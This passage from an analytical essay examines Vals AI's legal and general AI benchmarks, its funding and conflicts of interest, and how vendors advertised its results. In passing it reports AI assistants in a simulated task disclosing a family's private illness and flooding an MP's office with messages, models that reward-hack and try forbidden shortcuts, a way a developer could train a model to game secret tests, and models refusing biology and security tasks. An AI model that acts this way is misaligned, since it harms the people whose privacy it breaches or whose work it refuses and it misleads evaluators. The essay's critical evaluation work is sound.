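For the same reason, Counsel Stack's result is good evidence of its own performance but poor evidence of how legal research products perform in general. Its first place also means less because the comparison did not include the products that most lawyers use.

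Vendors with good results advertised them. Counsel Stack built a web page, *Ranked First Against Lawyers, ChatGPT, and Legal AI*, around the October result. Alexi (2025) called its own result independent validation and pointed out that many well-known companies had stayed out. In *Vincent AI Meets or Exceeds Human Benchmarks in Legal GenAI Benchmarking Study* (2025), vLex announced that Vincent AI was ahead of the lawyers or within the margin of error on four of five tasks. That is a fair summary of those four, but Vincent AI scored 26 points below the lawyers on the fifth, redlining.

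In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *vLex + Vecflow Comment on Vals AI Study Results* (2025), Vecflow called Oliver's research capabilities "unmatched in the legal tech sector". Oliver was the only product left in the research task, and it scored lower than the lawyers.

### From a higher score to "better than lawyers"

Many readers concluded from the two studies that AI is now better than lawyers. That conclusion needs four premises:

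1. The products scored above the Lawyer Baseline.
2. A higher score means a better answer.
3. The lawyers in the studies did as well as lawyers normally do.
4. The questions represent the work that clients pay lawyers for.

The scores support the first premise for only some tasks. In the February report, at least one product clearly beat the lawyers at answering questions about documents, summarizing documents, and analyzing transcripts. The lawyers did better at redlining and research on SEC filings, and the other two tasks were close. In the October report, all four products scored higher than the lawyers overall, but the lawyers did better on four of the ten question types.

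The grading affects whether those higher scores mean better answers. February's rubric gave credit for each required point, so longer answers had more chances to earn it, and Vals AI found that they scored higher on some tasks. Harvey's list of changes to the license agreement included the right one, but a lawyer would have had to check all the false ones too. The lawyers also didn't know who would read their answers or why, information they would normally use to decide how much detail to give.

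Vals can reply that some of the omissions were real mistakes, since a client who did not know about the period for fixing a breach might end a contract too early. The October study also partly addresses the objection, because its human graders could deduct points for overlong answers and the lawyers still scored lower on all three criteria. But human grading had problems too. Vals AI acknowledges that the graders gave ChatGPT an average of half a point "for unknown reasons" on a question about campaign contribution limits that it did not try to answer.

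The third premise is harder to assess without knowing how many lawyers took part. The February report's error bars estimate how much the score might change with different questions, but not with different lawyers. If only a few people answered each type of question, one careless or unusually good lawyer could have moved the baseline by several points. Artificial Lawyer notes that the October lawyers also seem to have had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send weak answers back.

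The lawyers in the February report thought they were working for a client, so they were less likely to treat the work as a test. "Average" lawyers are also a reasonable comparison for a firm deciding how to handle routine work. But lawyers at leading firms wrote the answer key, just as experts did for Finance Agent, so the studies cannot show that a product is better than the best lawyers.

The questions were also much simpler than a lawyer's work. Each product got a single prompt and could not ask what the client wanted, and no one followed up on its answer. The format restricted the products as well as the lawyers, because Vals did not use the special workflows that some products have for tasks such as comparing the law of all 50 states. Tara Waters, who led the February project for Vals, told Artificial Lawyer that accuracy is not the only thing that matters, but that how people work with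 a product is very hard to measure at scale.

Waters also noted that the October study did not cover research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble. Vals AI counted more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which people had submitted AI-written material with invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. A product that gives good answers on average can still be dangerous if a lawyer files a bad one without checking it.

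The evidence supports only the conclusion that some products answered short, self-contained questions more completely than average lawyers, and much faster. That makes them useful for a first draft or a first look at a long document, but a firm would still have to review their work, because the best product in October lost 19% of the points for accuracy.

### Reception and what followed

The legal press welcomed the first report. LawSites urged anyone who doubted that AI could do lawyers' work to read it. The LawSites writer did find it odd that Vals both praised Vincent AI for refusing to answer when it lacked data and marked it down for doing so. Artificial Lawyer was more impressed by how well the products did as a group than by the differences between them.

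Reaction to the October report was more mixed, mainly because of the missing vendors. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* mentioned their absence in its headline. LawSites called the study a rare like-for-like comparison but thought it was weaker without the three largest platforms, though it did not blame Vals for their absence. Artificial Lawyer was not surprised that software beat people at searching huge collections of text, and suggested that clients who pay a lot for legal research should talk to their law firms.

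The most critical response came from Elevate, a company that sells legal services and technology. Its *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2025) argued that the February report left out details of its method, so readers had to guess whether the results applied to their own work. Elevate's *Debunking the Myth* (2025), published after the second report, complained that people were again declaring AI better than humans without examining the evidence. The earlier post acknowledged that Vals had not made so broad a claim.

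Law firms supported the reports mostly by taking part. All four firms that Vals named in February contributed questions again in October, and Paul Hastings and Paul Weiss were also listed. Law librarians helped grade the October answers.

Vals has also published reports on single products, but they contain no new tests. Vals AI's *CoCounsel* (2025), for example, repeats the product's February scores and lists "key strengths" but no weaknesses. The pages on the other products have the same format, which suits advertising, and Alexi's announcement links to the Vals page on its product.

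Vals planned to repeat the study every year, but it does not appear to have published a 2026 edition. In December 2026, Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025) still showed the scores from February 2025. The products have changed since then, and Thomson Reuters now has attorneys review CoCounsel's work on the company's own benchmark, as Alexander (2026) describes.

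## In what sense Vals AI is independent

Krishnan describes Vals as "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence". Vals is independent in that it sells no model of its own and runs its tests itself. "Independent" could also mean that it does not rely on the companies it ranks for money or access, or that outsiders can check its work. But some of those companies probably pay Vals, and outsiders can check only part of what it does.

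### Running the tests

It matters who runs a test because small changes in procedure can reverse the result. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper on who should test legal AI, describes how Google used an unusual prompting method on the MMLU exam and announced that its Gemini model had beaten GPT-4. When both models were tested under the same conditions, GPT-4 scored higher.

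Vals is independent in that it has no model of its own to promote, but it still has to decide how to treat models that behave differently. Anthropic's Claude models often refuse tasks that touch on biology or computer security. For several of these models, Vals lets an older Claude model take over after a refusal. It ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol without a fallback and counted refusals as failures.

How Vals AI counts fallbacks can decide which model ranks first. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.64% with its fallbacks, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 87.27%. It would have scored 79.77% if the tasks that went to a fallback had counted as failures. Vals AI published both figures but ranked the model by the higher one.

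Vals also uses graders made by developers whose models it ranks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna grades the Excel benchmark, though one of Anthropic's Claude models ranks first on it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviews failed checks in Vibe Code Bench 1-100, which tests whether a model can make a long series of changes to one application.

### Money and access

Some of the developers that Vals AI ranks probably pay it, though Vals does not publish a list of customers. The analyst firm Sacra includes model developers among Vals's customers, and Vals offers "evaluation infrastructure for labs and engineering teams" ("labs" is the industry's word for model developers). Neither Sacra nor Vals names a contract or a sum.

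Li and colleagues compare Vals to the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because bond issuers pay these agencies to rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis both agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The agencies sold no mortgages and did their own analysis, but they still had a reason to please their customers.

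Vals does publish results that large developers will not like. In one experiment, it asked six AI assistants to recover a £350 train fare after the deadline for claims had passed, with simulated recipients answering all their messages. Vals reported that Anthropic's Fable told five organizations about a private family illness, and that Grok sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member of Parliament. This is evidence that developers do not control what Vals publishes, although nobody outside the company can know whether it has held anything back.

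The relationship is closer in the Web Search Index, which compares search tools for AI agents. Four of the makers of these tools, Exa, Keenable, Parallel and Tavily, are "partners" on the index. Vals says it runs the index independently with the same settings for every provider, but does not explain what the partners contribute or whether they pay. Keenable's tool ranked first when Vals added it.

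Vals has more secure access to models than to legal products. It usually tests a model through the same paid service that the developer offers to other customers, so a developer that disliked its scores could not easily keep it out. Li and colleagues write that Vals can produce results within hours of receiving a model, but a developer could choose to give early access only to testers it likes. Legal vendors have more power, since Vals tests their products only with their consent and has let them withdraw before publication.

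### Selling the validation questions

A bank that has built its own research assistant can run it on a licensed validation set, which no developer could have found online, and compare its score with those of well-known models. On Finance Agent, the correlation of 0.98 shows that the validation and test questions are similar enough for this comparison to be a good rough guide.

That similarity becomes a problem if a ranked developer buys the validation set. The two sets cover the same nine categories, and Vals grades both with the same kind of rubric. A developer could train a model on the validation questions, or on thousands of imitations of them, until the model learned what the rubrics reward. For example, it might learn to give two causes for a rise in profit instead of one. Its score on the secret test would go up even though the developer had never seen a test question. Some of what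 the model learned might be useful to a bank, but some would only help it pass Vals's tests.

The high correlation would not reveal this kind of training, because a model that had learned the general style of the questions would improve on both sets and its two scores would still match. Only a model that had memorized particular validation questions would score suspiciously higher on the validation set than on the other.

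Vals uses such a comparison in CUA-bench, in which models play three video games that Vals names and three that it keeps secret. A model trained on the named games should do noticeably better on them than on the secret ones. To detect broader training for Finance Agent, Vals would need new questions by other experts, written and graded in a different style.

According to Li and colleagues, Vals AI limits the number of runs on its private test sets, which makes it harder to improve a model by trial and error on the test. The limit does not prevent developers from practicing on the validation questions. Vals AI does not say whether any model developer has bought those questions, or whether the license forbids training on them.

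### What the investors own

Andreessen Horowitz led Vals's Series A. It has also led funding rounds for Mistral and Thinking Machines, whose models Vals ranks, and for the legal AI company Harvey. Li and colleagues don't mention these investments in their post about Vals, though the legal notice under it links to a list of the firm's holdings.

There is no sign that these companies have received special treatment. Thinking Machines' Inkling ranked 30th of 43 models on the Vals Index when Vals first tested it, and Mistral Large 4 later ranked 17th of 30. But mediocre ranks don't rule out favoritism, because the models might have ranked lower without it.

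Vals AI calls its benchmarks "unbiased", but its description of how it works includes no conflict-of-interest policy. A useful policy would name the ranked companies that are customers and state whether customers or investors can see results early or delay them. A disclosure can be short. In three sentences, Guha and colleagues disclose that one of them advises companies working on language models and is a partner in a venture firm, and that another has consulted for Casetext, the company that created CoCounsel.

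#### NextLadder Ventures

The Gates Foundation and other donors set up NextLadder in 2025 to fund AI tools for people in financial or legal difficulty and those who help them. NextLadder invested in Vals in August 2026. In November, Vals published two benchmarks it had produced with NextLadder's involvement.

Financial Coaching Bench has 256 scenarios, ranging from a debt collector's letter to opening a first checking account. A model advises a simulated client over several messages, and Vals grades the advice against a checklist written by practitioners. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.2%, but the top twelve models were within 2.4 points of one another. MiMo V2.6 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, came fifth at less than 1% of Opus's cost.

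The other benchmark tests how well a model can serve as a first contact for people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports results for 23 models on 252 scenarios involving the law of six US states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the models could ask questions and search the web. They met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for directing the person to a specific local service. Many gave a national directory instead, so the person still has to work out which office covers their area.

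Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came first with 76.37%, though its lead over the next two models was within the margin of error. Every model failed because Vals had set 80% as the threshold for a dependable first contact. Qwen would have passed if the threshold had been 75%.

NextLadder could benefit from these findings. It funds specialized tools, which look more necessary if general-purpose models fall short, and as a shareholder in Vals, it gains when Vals gets more attention. Anthropic has also been NextLadder's technology partner since 2025, and an Anthropic model came first in financial coaching. But so many models were nearly tied that first place means little, and a Chinese competitor won the legal test. A sponsor would more plausibly influence the choice of subject or the 80% threshold than the order of the models, but there is no evidence that NextLadder influenced either the subject or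 the threshold.

When Vals AI announced Financial Coaching Bench, it disclosed that NextLadder had supported the work, but not that NextLadder also owned part of Vals AI. Readers would have had to find that in Krishnan's funding post from three months earlier.

#### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey wrote the Legal Agent Benchmark, and Vals runs it using tasks that Harvey has not published. Vals uses it to rank general-purpose models, so Harvey's own product is not among those tested.

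Harvey still has an interest in the result, because a law firm could use one of these models directly instead of paying for Harvey, and low scores make that look unwise. The scores are low largely because the grading is all-or-nothing. Under that standard, the best model completed 27.08% of tasks in the fall of 2026. In its separate index for legal work, Vals instead counts the share of individual criteria that a model meets, and the best model scored 96.3% on the same benchmark. The strict standard is defensible, since one wrong date can ruin a contract, but a buyer should see both numbers.

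Because Vals runs the test, Harvey cannot choose favorable settings or leave out inconvenient models. But Harvey wrote the questions and continues to correct them, so the questions are not independent. When Vals adopted Harvey's latest corrections along with a new harness, Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 19.58% to 27.08% and overtook Meta's Wonder Full, which rose from 21.67% to 23.33%. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the corrections, because they cannot see the tasks.

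Guha and colleagues warn that vendors can define tasks and choose samples to suit their own products. They also complain that developers reveal little about the data and methods behind their internal tests, citing BigLaw Bench, an earlier Harvey benchmark. Similarly, a third of the Vals Science Index comes from BioMysteryBench, a test written by Anthropic, which also develops models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads that test with 83.70%, against 80.74% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which leads the overall index. The test has only 90 problems, so a three-point gap could easily be chance. It is also public, so anyone who suspects a bias can examine the problems.

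### Secret tests and outside checks

The argument for keeping a test secret is that contamination soon ruins a published one, and its owner then has to pay experts to write another. Guha and colleagues accept this argument but point out that openness builds trust and lets other researchers find errors.

Secret test questions make conflicting results hard to explain, as a dispute over a legal research tool from Thomson Reuters shows. In an academic study, the tool gave false or unsupported answers to 33% of the questions. The company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of about 10%. The academics had published their questions, but Thomson Reuters had not published its own, so nobody could tell whether the company's questions were easier or the academics' were unusually hard.

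Vals publishes sample questions but keeps its test questions secret. An outsider can judge whether the samples are realistic and well graded, but cannot confirm a score or check the rest of the test for mistakes. Anyone with enough money can repeat the whole test on a public benchmark such as BioMysteryBench.

Guha and colleagues do not discuss Vals, and they state that no public benchmark exists for redlining or legal research, both of which Vals tested in 2025. They may have overlooked its reports, or may not count a test with secret questions as public. Their analysis still helps in judging Vals. They argue that vendors and law firms have the resources to test legal AI but face conflicts of interest, while academics are more trustworthy but lack money and access to products. Vals can afford to retest models constantly, which academics rarely can, but it funds this through investment and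 commercial work.

The paper prefers that an organization with enough money follow the example of the US standards agency NIST, which has tested face recognition software since 1994. NIST also keeps its test data private, so secrecy alone does not disqualify an evaluator. But NIST is a public agency that does not depend on investors or on selling services to the companies it tests. Vals could partly make up for this difference by letting an outside auditor inspect its questions in confidence, or by publishing test questions once it stops using them.

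#### Attorney review

Alexander, who is responsible for the reliability of CoCounsel at Thomson Reuters, makes a different criticism of automated benchmarks. He argues that checking whether an answer contains the expected points can miss serious faults. For example, an answer may state the law correctly but cite a real case that does not support the statement. His company's own benchmark therefore uses both automated checks and experienced attorneys, who judge whether the work is correct, complete, readable and fit for professional use.

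The attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours, and they preferred it to the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them. If this result is right, it is a problem for any test that treats one expert's answer as the standard, as Vals's rubrics often do.

Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel, wrote the test and reported the result. Alexander gives no scores for competing products, and the company stayed out of Vals's October 2025 study. Its argument for expert review is sound, but its figures are less independent than Vals's. Expert review would be too slow and expensive for Vals to use on every new model.

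#### Corrections and incidents

Vals regularly publishes corrections, usually as a new version of a benchmark with a note about what changed. A striking example is ProofBench, in which models write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In the summer of 2026, Vals found that it had stated some problems incorrectly and that its grader had rejected correct proofs for taking too long to check. It fixed both and made the grader reject proofs that skip a step or assume what they need. Claude Opus 5's score then rose from 78% to 99%, so flaws in the test probably caused nearly all of its apparent failures.

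Other corrections have been smaller. When Vals regraded Vibe Code Bench in November, it fixed impossible or ambiguous checks. It also changed the scoring of its education benchmark, SAGE, which had rewarded models that never took points off a student's work. Vals deserves credit for announcing these mistakes, but the announcements describe the kinds of error without listing the questions, so outsiders cannot judge whether other errors remain.

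In November 2026, Vals added an Incidents page to its site that records cheating by models, "reward hacking" (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and other signs of misaligned behavior. The first entries come from Vals's own tests, and outsiders can submit reports. An earlier audit of three benchmarks found that newer models increasingly try forbidden shortcuts. The page helps readers judge whether a model earned its score, but it doesn't record Vals's own errors.

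#### Other evaluators

Two better-known ranking organizations have similar problems. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. Guha and colleagues cite research showing that Arena let a few favored developers test many versions privately and publish only the best, and that Meta entered a version of a model that differed from the one it released. Andreessen Horowitz also co-led Arena's first large funding round, in 2025. Artificial Analysis, like Vals, publishes free rankings and sells services to companies. Many of the tests it runs are public, so outsiders can repeat them, but developers can also train on them.

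### Who uses the scores

Krishnan claims that five major developers cite Vals in their model cards, but he does not list the citations. Anthropic included Finance Agent among the main results when it announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Developers choose which scores to cite, so a citation shows that the developer found the score worth advertising. Anthropic could truthfully report that Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Finance Agent without mentioning that the model completed only 5.0% of the tasks on Harvey's benchmark.

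There is less public evidence of use by companies and government. Krishnan says that some of the largest corporate users of AI choose models with Vals's help, but names none. The best-documented commercial use is by the legal vendors that advertised their 2025 results. Vals's site has a page for government. Krishnan does not say what support Vals gave the Department of Commerce and members of Congress, whether the government paid for it, or whether it affected any decision.
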